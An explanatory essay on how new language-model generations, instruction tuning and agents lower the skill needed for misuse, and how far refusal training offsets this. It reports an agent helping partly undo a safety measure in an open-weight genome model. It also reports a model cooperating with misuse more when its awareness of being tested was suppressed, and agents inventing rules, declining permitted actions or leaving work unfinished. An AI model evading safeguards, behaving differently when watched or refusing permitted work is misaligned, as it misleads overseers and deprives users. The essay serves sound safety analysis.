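# How successive generations of language models change the skill needed for misuse

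## What is the misuse threshold, and how would a new model move it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Developers make one by training a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Every few months, developers release a new model generation to replace their earlier models. Some generations get more of this initial training (pre-training), some get more of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse requests (post-training), and many get both. A new generation will usually do more with a plain request than its predecessor did, and it may do so for untrained people who want to break into a network or make a weapon.

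The misuse threshold for a given model and harmful task is the lowest level of skill at which a person using the model has a specified chance of completing the task. When a new generation lowers the threshold, some people who would have failed with the old model can succeed with the new one.

The stated chance matters more than it may seem to. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated what share of three groups could synthesise a virus in a laboratory: about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.1% of everyone else in the model. Righetti then supposed a future AI system that could coach people through the work, and put the shares at 40%, 11% and 1%. Read those shares as the chances of a typical member of each group. If the stated chance is 10%, the threshold drops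 from the doctorate to the bachelor's degree. If it is 50%, none of the groups reaches it with or without the AI system, and at this resolution the threshold has not moved at all. (The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the ten-point rise for the bachelor's group is a stipulation that defines the scenario.)

Uplift is a different quantity: how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, which is the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio,

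U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it),

so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold gain. They also want a third test in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Where people without the model never succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a newly possible harm. It is a crude flag, since U is infinite whether 1% or 90% of the people with the model succeed. Large uplift can also leave a group well short of the threshold: Righetti's third group gains tenfold and still fails 99 times in 100.

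Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the RAND Corporation applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between two model versions, with no human participants.

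The answer also depends on the baseline. Researchers most often compare against the internet alone, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built into them, so a control group with "only the internet" may also be getting some help from AI. OpenAI's policy uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Comparing each model with the one before it measures only the latest gain, and several small gains can add up to a large one over the 2021 baseline.

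"Novice" is just as loosely defined. It ordinarily means a person with little or no training in the task. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's policy as covering "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and an earlier Anthropic policy gives an undergraduate science degree as its example. Depending on the source, a novice could be a biology graduate or someone who has never held a pipette, and the two probably fall on opposite sides of some thresholds.

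Those developer policies contain capability thresholds, passages that describe a dangerous level of ability and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording. Some passages resemble a misuse threshold but don't state a probability. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them, according to the critique of OpenAI's framework. Other passages don't mention anyone's skill. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "High" level for computer attacks by automating them.

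A company can also move a capability threshold by revising its policy, which does not change the skill an attacker needs. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, and the May version revised one of the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 tries, and OpenAI classed the model as High. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 tries but crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy, which had none for computer attacks.

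### An old idea

The comparison behind the misuse threshold dates from 2019, when OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted malicious actors into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people with moderate programming skill who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. They admitted that nobody knew how to compare the "misusability" of two models with different strengths, and suggested looking at the time and expertise needed to produce a given amount of text of a given quality, with and without a model.

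Solaiman and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their evidence came from monitoring online forums, where they found people discussing misuse, but with little technical understanding and no working code. They concluded that the danger from the lower tiers was less immediate than they had thought, but they expected it to grow. Easy interfaces had already let unskilled people use other attack tools, and they predicted that the skill needed to use language models, for good or ill, would also fall over time. They thought better tools would narrow the gap between the lower and higher tiers without closing it.

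OpenAI's researchers returned to the question with GPT-3 in 2020. They argued that spam, phishing and fraudulent essays all depend on people who can write well enough, so a model that writes well lowers the cost of producing them. Yet they had found few experiments on the forums since GPT-2 and no successful deployments, and the threat analysts they consulted saw no discernible change in how well-resourced groups operated. They attributed much of this to the models' unreliability. A propaganda bot that writes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. They thought significant improvements in reliability could change this.

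Time and expertise per page is a nearly complete measure for spam, because the text is the product. Text is only part of what a network intrusion or a pathogen requires, so the measure for those has to cover more than producing text.

### What the person still has to bring

Someone attempting a harmful task with a model needs to get the model to do the work, know enough about the subject, and catch the model's mistakes. They also need materials, hands-on skill, and the intent to do harm, none of which a text model can supply.

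In 2019, training and running a language model took some knowledge of machine learning, and getting consistent output took a good deal of trial and error. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, could follow plain requests. Something similar is now happening to specialist software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers adding chat interfaces to chemical and biological design tools so that non-experts can operate them, though it finds little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use. Skill was still a barrier for the reporter who wrote Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, who has a doctorate in neuroscience but could do nothing useful with the results after looking up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor.

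Language models seem to help most with subject knowledge. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting the information synthesised and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". This contrasts with an early argument that models were not a worry because a search engine already gives access to the same facts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models often reached expert scores on computer-based biology tasks. But a person still needs some subject knowledge to know what to ask for.

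The skill of catching a model's mistakes is easy to overlook because anyone could catch them in the early text tasks. When researchers at Cornell first tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, they generated 20 with each size of model and kept the three or four most readable. Any literate person can make that selection, but very few laypeople can pick the best of 20 laboratory protocols. A novice's results in the laboratory therefore depend on how often the model is right, and on whether it can find the fault when the novice describes what went wrong. This means a more accurate model lowers the skill needed even if it offers no new knowledge.

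Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and class the barriers at several of them as physical or as tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. Misuse also depends on intent, which is separate from skill and affects how many people above the threshold would attempt an attack. According to Transformer, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But ability and intent may not be independent. In Righetti's model, AI coaching doubles the rate at which capable people without doctorates attempt an attack, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year in the bachelor's group. The doubling is a guess, but a reasonable one, because some people may attempt an attack only once it looks feasible.

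### Why the threshold can stand still and then drop

Suppose a task has three steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of completing the task is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. For example, a person with hypothetical chances of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would complete the task 6.4% of the time.

| Help from a model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Overall |
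|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4% |
| Perfect help on the two easy steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Help on the hard step only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |

Perfect help on two of the three steps adds 3.6 percentage points, and partial help on the hard step adds 25.6. Both together add 43.6, more than the sum of the two, so removing the last barrier can matter a great deal. Righetti reports the same point from interviews with biosecurity experts, many of whom compared the defences to layers of Swiss cheese, where removing several layers can have a multiplied effect.

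Suppose the stated chance is 25%. One release raises the person's chance on each of the two easy steps to 0.9, but the hard step stays at 0.1, so the overall chance rises only to 8.1%. The next release raises both easy steps to 1, and the overall chance reaches 10%. Tests of those two steps would show steady progress up to a perfect score, while the person remained well below the threshold. A later release then raises the hard step to 0.5, which brings the overall chance to 50%. The early releases do lower the threshold a little. Before them, someone with a 0.8 chance on each easy step needed 0.39 on the hard step to reach 25% overall, and after them 0.25 is enough. More help with the easy steps can't lower that figure further, because the person already completes them every time.

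The early movement would be hard to detect in a trial that scored only final success, because telling a 6.4% success rate from a 10% one with conventional statistical confidence takes roughly 900 people in each group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points along a protocol. This would show which step had changed.

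The chain is a simplification that mostly understates the risk. Some steps have alternative routes, and a person needs only one of them. If a step has two independent routes with a 0.1 chance of success each, the chance of completing it is 0.19, because the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.9. The unaided total in the example then rises from 6.4% to 12%. Repeated attempts have the same effect, but only if they are independent, and a novice who cannot tell why the last attempt failed may fail again. The chain also treats each step as either a success or a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that an attacker's preparation can hardly fail outright but varies greatly in quality, which affects later steps. Help with an "easy" step may therefore raise the chance of success on a hard one, and simply multiplying the steps' chances leaves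 this out.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues think that the physical and hands-on stages currently hold the total down, but that design software and laboratory automation are wearing those barriers away. They call the reassurance these barriers offer "a monitored, time-limited assumption". No one can check their chain of steps against a record of attacks, because sophisticated modern biological attacks have effectively never happened. Nearly every step of a computer attack takes place on a computer, so the hard step is more likely than in biology to be one that a better model can perform.

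### Lower floor, higher ceiling

A model can make experts more dangerous without moving the misuse threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes these two effects. Language models mainly make existing knowledge accessible to more people, which lowers the threshold. Biological design tools, programs that predict or propose proteins and other biological structures, expand what the most capable people can make. Together, the two kinds of tool put these expanded capabilities within reach of more people.

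Righetti's report covers the floor, meaning the spread of known skills to more people, so Righetti suggests reading its estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk. Which group gains most depends on whether the rise is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The estimate for people with biology doctorates goes from 20% to 40%, the largest rise in percentage points but the smallest as a ratio. The estimate for the third group, the untrained, goes from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold rise but less than one percentage point. Because the third group has about 200 million people and the doctorate group about 150,000, a tiny rise among the untrained can add more capable people than a doubling among the experts.

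The two effects may soon combine. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to start choosing and running the specialist biology tools themselves and explaining the results in ordinary language. Releasing such an agent would let people use design tools they could not have operated on their own, but how much of the remaining work they could do would still depend on the hard steps.

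## Why does better instruction following make misuse easier?

Getting an early language model to do a task took some expertise, because a model fresh from pre-training only continues text. OpenAI's usual example was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and going on to relativity, the big bang and evolution, as reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a web page, such a request could easily be part of a list of similar requests.

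*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gives an arithmetic example. A person who types "What is 15 times 37?" wants 555, but a text predictor could just as plausibly continue with another exam question. GPT-3 could often do what people wanted if they knew how to ask. An experienced user would write text that the answer would naturally follow, such as two questions with their answers and then the new question. Someone who didn't know this trick might well have concluded that the model was useless.

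InstructGPT, which became OpenAI's default model for paying customers in January 2022, answered the moon landing request with a sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

### How instruction training works

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human judgements. The company hired about 40 contractors and used their work in three steps (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

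The contractors first wrote good answers to requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.

Next, the contractors compared answers that models had written. For each of about 33,000 requests, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The difference between two answers' scores determines how likely a contractor is to prefer one to the other:

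P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a contractor prefers. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. Ranking collects these choices efficiently, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

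The last step is reinforcement learning, which needs no new human answers. The model writes a response to one of about 31,000 customer requests, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers lowered the score when the model drifted too far from the version trained on demonstrations. Without this penalty, the model can learn to write text that scores well but that people wouldn't like.

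The reinforcement learning for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little extra training can't teach a model much that is new. If that is right, a developer can lower the skill needed for misuse without adding any dangerous knowledge to a model, by making its existing knowledge available to people who lacked the prompting skill to reach it.

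### What the InstructGPT researchers found

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare the models' answers to requests from customers whose data had been kept out of training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Greater knowledge is very unlikely to explain this preference, because the small InstructGPT did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of the same size.

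The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The examples therefore raised GPT-3's share of wins from about 15% to 29%, which gives a rough idea of how much prompting skill mattered in 2022. The estimate is rough because the researchers measured which answers people preferred, but not how much time or skill a user needed to get a good one.

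InstructGPT also followed instructions in areas that its training had barely touched. More than 96% of the training requests were in English, yet the model could often answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed requests in other languages. The training seems to have taught it something general about following requests, which suggests that a model doesn't need practice on harmful requests to comply with them.

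The results on offensive text show the same pattern. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When told to be maximally biased, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 of equal size. Instruction training had strengthened the effect of both the respectful and the biased instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues drew the conclusion themselves: following users' intentions better "also makes them easier to misuse". They had misinformation and hateful or abusive text in mind, and they thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually did as they were told even where this could cause harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* likewise admits that the InstructGPT models "don't reliably refuse harmful tasks". (Developers now train models separately to refuse.)

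The toxicity result on its own may be weak evidence that misuse has become easier, because nearly anyone can write a hateful paragraph unaided.

 The result shows that the model had become more obedient. It doesn't show that anyone could now do harm that had been beyond them.

### One writing task in four stages

A harmless task shows more clearly which skills a user might no longer need. Suppose someone wants a 200-word item for a village newsletter, in the newsletter's usual style, announcing that the library will open on Sundays.

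In 2019, the dependable way to get GPT-2 to write in a particular style was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of that style. A user who wanted newsletters would collect many old ones, clean up the text, rent a suitable computer and run the training software for several hours. They would then generate a batch and pick the best. If they wanted recipes the following week, they would have to repeat the process with a collection of recipes.

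GPT-3 removed the need for programming, training data and knowledge of machine learning. The user could paste a few old items into the prompt, add the new headline and let the model continue. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a similar method for news stories. Given only the first sentence of a story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and added replies and follow-up tweets. With three earlier articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote short news articles. Groups of about 80 Americans judged whether such articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time for GPT-3, barely better than chance, and 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model. The user still had to know that the model continues patterns, and had to find good examples.

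McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, observed the same change with extremist text. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had expected some malicious actors to alter a model's training data to slant its output. McGuffie and Newhouse, who worked at a terrorism research centre in California, had done this with GPT-2. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and the model could then write in only one style. GPT-3 needed only a few short samples in the prompt, and changing the ideology or format meant changing the samples. McGuffie and Newhouse called this a "vastly reduced barrier to entry".

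Their comparison is good evidence about technical skill, since the same centre tried both models on similar material. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the testers judged the output themselves and were specialists who knew what convincing extremist writing looks like. They proposed a survey of whether readers would believe such text, but did not run it. They had access to GPT-3 through an OpenAI programme for academics and considered the company's precautions strong, but they worried more about a copy of the model without them.

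InstructGPT made the worked examples unnecessary. The user could ask for the newsletter item in one plain sentence, without knowing how text predictors behave. They still had to supply the opening hours, check the result, put it into the newsletter and send it out.

An agent can take over much of that as well. It is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system and an email account. The model issues a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. If asked to send out the announcement, an agent could look up the hours, write the item, fit it into the layout and email it to subscribers. The user no longer has to break the job into steps or operate the other programs, but still has to provide the accounts and permissions and catch mistakes such as a wrong date.

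### Usability, reliability and efficiency

Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford examined what such improvements would mean for propaganda, drawing on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They expected language models to become more usable (easier to apply to a task), more reliable (less likely to produce obvious errors) and more efficient (cheaper for the same amount of useful output). They thought better usability and reliability could let less skilled propagandists use models with less human oversight. Efficiency would mostly affect how many groups could afford to use a model and how much they could produce.

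A small calculation in their report shows how reliability and labour interact. Suppose a propagandist pays writers w dollars an hour, and each can write H posts an hour or review R posts an hour. Writing n posts by hand costs nw/H. If only a share p of a model's posts are usable, someone has to review n/p of them to get n good ones. At a generating cost of c dollars per post, the total is (n/p)(c + w/R). When c is close to zero, the model is cheaper as long as

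R/H > 1/p.

If one post in five is usable, reviewing generated posts is faster than writing them only if a reviewer can get through more than five in the time it takes to write one, which is not hard with tweets. As the usable share, p, approaches 1, there are fewer posts to discard, and the propagandist may stop reviewing. Some operations can stop long before that, since, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, a few incoherent tweets don't matter much if the aim is to cause chaos around a topic.

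The calculation assumes that the reviewer can tell a usable output from a bad one, which is reasonable for tweets but not for laboratory protocols reviewed by a novice.

Goldstein and colleagues also describe a case in which easier tools seem to have changed what propagandists did. Making a photorealistic face once meant running an image model on one's own equipment. After a website began offering such faces to any visitor, AI-generated profile pictures became common in influence operations. The researchers think it quite possible that many operations would never have used them without the easy tool. They can't prove it, since the pictures were also improving. Still, fake profile pictures are a good test of the idea, because the operators already had the motive and the accounts and lacked only a convenient way to get a face.

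### What agents have changed

All of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced many times. Users of current chatbots rarely need worked examples to get a newsletter item, and for simple tasks, skilled prompters have lost most of the advantage they had over beginners in 2020. More recently, models have become able to operate other software for users, including software that used to require specialist training.

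In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black cite studies in which agents already run biological design tools and combine them in sequence to design working proteins. They argue that agents can also help people modify such tools or build new ones. Earlier discussions mostly considered running the tools. Modifying them matters because developers of open-weight biology models sometimes build in safety measures, and have relied partly on those measures being hard to undo.

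Black and Lukosiute tested this on a small scale. Black, who has the relevant expertise, had spent several weeks testing a safety measure in an open-weight genome model and had partly undone it. In March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, set out to repeat the result with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She finished in a weekend for about $760. She and Black judged that the agent had done all the hard parts.

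This was one person's attempt, with no control group. Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers had published since Black's work, so her task may have been easier than his. The retrained model improved clearly on its training data, but its improvement on data held back for testing was smaller and not statistically significant. The paper considers the misuse risk from this particular model low because better public models already exist.

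What interests me less than the speed, one might add, is the division of labour.

Lukosiute had experience in AI engineering and the agent made up for her lack of biology, so the experiment is weak evidence about what someone with neither could do. She also had to deal with the agent's errors. After a restart, it left out a correction it had made earlier, and she did not notice. Black checked afterwards that the dataset was correct, but a novice working alone would not have had anyone to do this.

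### When the hard part lies elsewhere

The main objection to this argument is that difficulty using a model rarely stops people from misusing it. A would-be attacker who lacks a pathogen, a laboratory or the knowledge of how to work in one gains little from a model that follows instructions better. Goldstein and colleagues note that even a propagandist needs more than text, because they also have to distribute it and find an audience that will believe it.

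The objection is correct for some tasks. As in the earlier three-step example, perfect help with an easy step adds little if another step is still hard.

The skills a person needs for misuse overlap. They have to operate the model, know the subject, catch mistakes, and handle the physical work and materials. Instruction training directly reduces the skill needed to operate the model. It also affects subject knowledge, because a person who can ask in plain words can ask what a term means, describe a problem, and ask again when the answer makes no sense. They can therefore learn more from a newer model even if it contains no more information than its predecessor.

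A model's ability to catch mistakes depends on the task. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, doing some of the checking that a programmer would have done. It can't check a laboratory procedure this way unless someone carries it out and accurately reports what happened, and a novice may not know which details to report. Ease of use should therefore reduce the required skill most for tasks done entirely on a computer, and least for tasks where the physical work is the hard step.

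Even when the work is done on a computer, agents can lack data, and better software doesn't fix that. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If a harmful capability depends on data that nobody has collected, an agent that writes excellent code may not help much. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong bottleneck, but they are unsure how often, since some narrow tasks may need little data and agents could help gather data scattered through published papers.

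## Does safety training cancel the effect?

A model that follows instructions well should also follow its developer's instructions, including a rule against helping with weapons. If so, the training that made models easier to use also made them easier to control, and a new generation could understand attackers' requests better and still help them less. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites InstructGPT as a case where safety and usefulness improved together, because customers preferred models that were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. OpenAI warned that the two would not always go together.

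GPT-4, released in 2023, gave forbidden help less often than GPT-3.5, but the help it did give was better. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), it was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of the model's tests and risks, listed "increased adeptness at providing illicit advice".

### Willingness and competence

How much a model contributes to a harmful task depends on how often it complies and on how useful its help is once it does. If c is the chance that the model complies, and a is the amount its help adds to the person's chance of success, then on average

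gain = c × a.

Safety training lowers c, while a more capable model raises a. Suppose an old model complies with half of the requests for help with two harmful tasks, and its replacement complies with 9%, a drop of 82%. All the figures here are invented.

| Task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (help was already useful) | 50% × 20 points = 10 points | 9% × 40 points = 3.6 points |
| Hard (help was nearly worthless) | 50% × 0.1 points = 0.05 points | 9% × 5 points = 0.45 points |

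Safety training more than cancels the new model's greater competence on the easy task, but on the hard task the gain is nine times what it was, even though compliance falls by the same 82%. That drop can offset at most about a 5.6-fold rise in competence, and competence can easily rise by more than that when the old model could barely do the task. Safety training is therefore least likely to offset the rise in competence when a new generation makes a task possible for the first time.

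To measure competence separately, developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply without refusing, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The public version has had refusal training and usually has other safeguards around it. Helpful-only models can also be a stage of production. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on an Anthropic training method, began with purely helpful assistants and then trained them to be harmless.

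In one recent release, safeguards roughly cancelled the gain in capability. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most tests of computer attack skills without safeguards, but that the two were comparable with safeguards in place. The result covers the safeguards as a whole, so it can't be attributed to refusal training alone.

### Early refusal training, 2022 to 2024

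Developers can teach refusal with the same human comparisons and reinforcement learning that teach instruction following. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons at Anthropic. For the first, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. For the second, they tried to get the model to help with harmful acts, such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses.

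A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other. For example, one trained only on helpfulness tended to prefer the answer that people had judged more harmful. Training on a mixture of the two sets largely solved this. The language models trained on both were very helpful and much less harmful, while those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The training also left the larger models' abilities intact and often improved their test scores, which means they still had the competence to help with the requests they refused.

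Some of the early models learned to be so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this was because refusing is easy to learn, since a model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline, whereas being helpful takes a different answer each time. The models had also learned from the crowdworkers' choices what to avoid, but not what a good response to a harmful request looked like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness requests in training.

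A year later, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. The researchers trained small open-weight models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses, most of them refusals. Without these examples, a version of Meta's LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 made the answers substantially less harmful and hardly changed the scores on general tests. With 2,000, however, the model was overly cautious about more than half of a set of harmless questions. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected experts to find ways around the training. People still sometimes bypass the safeguards on much newer models.

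The harmless questions came from an early version of a test by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*. The full test has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. The table gives the share of safe questions that each model refused. (A system prompt is text that an application's developer places ahead of the conversation.)

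| Model in 2023 | Refused in full | Refused in part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral's near-perfect score without a system prompt is misleading, because it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model. GPT-4 had the best balance. It refused all but one of the unsafe questions, and most of its needless refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues blame needless refusals on oversensitivity to particular words. A model that understands a whole sentence can rely less on single words such as "kill", which supports the view that better understanding leads to better refusals. But the models came from three companies and were all trained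 differently, so the comparison can't establish that GPT-4's better balance came from greater capability.

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to turn instruction following into a safeguard. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to subvert because they gave everyone's instructions the same weight. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text from tools such as web searches. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. When the two were compatible, as when a user asked a car sales chatbot to reply in Spanish, the model learned to follow both.

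The model's resistance to attempts to bypass its safety training improved by over 30%, although the training data included no such attempts. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) continues this line of work and describes training with five levels of authority.

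Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than with no system prompt. But ranking the developer's instructions first helps only if the developer has a rule that covers the request and the model recognises that it applies.

### Refusals from one Claude release to the next

If better instruction following reliably made models safer, each release should comply with harmful requests less often than the last. Anthropic's system cards allow a rough check because they report how often a model responds harmlessly to requests that break the company's rules and how often it refuses benign ones.

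| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 97.27% | not compared here |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 98.76% | about 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The first two harmless-response rates come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.1, and that model's needless-refusal rate comes from a summary by the newsletter writer Bhakthan. Anthropic reported the last two rows together after changing the tests, so models can be compared only within each pair of rows.

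Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Between Opus 4.6 and the more capable Mythos Preview, the share roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%. Nearly all of that rise came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added. Mythos Preview also refused the fewest benign requests, so its threshold for refusing may simply be higher.

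Later releases have not followed a steady trend either. Opus 5 had high harmless-response rates and some of the lowest needless-refusal rates of any recent model, although its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, reports a slightly lower harmless-response rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

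These rates are averages over requests that Anthropic chose, and differences of a point or two are weak evidence of how likely a determined person is to get help with a particular task. Harder requests are more informative when scores are this close to 100%, and Anthropic introduced experimental sets of harder harmful and benign requests with Opus 4.6.

Refusal matters more for agents, because an agent that complies does the work itself. Refusal rates differ even between models released a few months apart. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious computer security requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests needlessly. In tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the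 comparison, but refused malicious requests least often.

Opus 5.5 was also more competent at some harmful tasks. When Anthropic had a helpful-only variant plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, it was more capable than Opus 5 but slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. So for agents, both c and a seem to have risen between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, at least before the product safeguards. The two measurements come from different tests, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful result.

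Models may comply with harmful requests more often in real use than in any of these tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with the model recognising that it was being evaluated. The model then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, which suggests that part of its good behaviour in tests depends on recognising that it is being tested.

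Excess caution also takes a different form in agents. A Russian trade-press report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), quotes Anthropic's Edwin Arbus as saying in November 2026 that Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself during long tasks and follows them so strictly that it declines permitted actions. The report separately describes tests in which Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions, against 4% for Fable 5.1. The unfinished work may have causes other than caution, but a test made up of single questions would miss both problems.

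### When a student and an attacker ask the same question

Refusal training works best when a request reveals its purpose, but many requests don't. A student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker could all ask how a virus infects cells, and a correct answer would help all of them. Such questions are called dual-use. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), most high-risk biology questions are dual-use.

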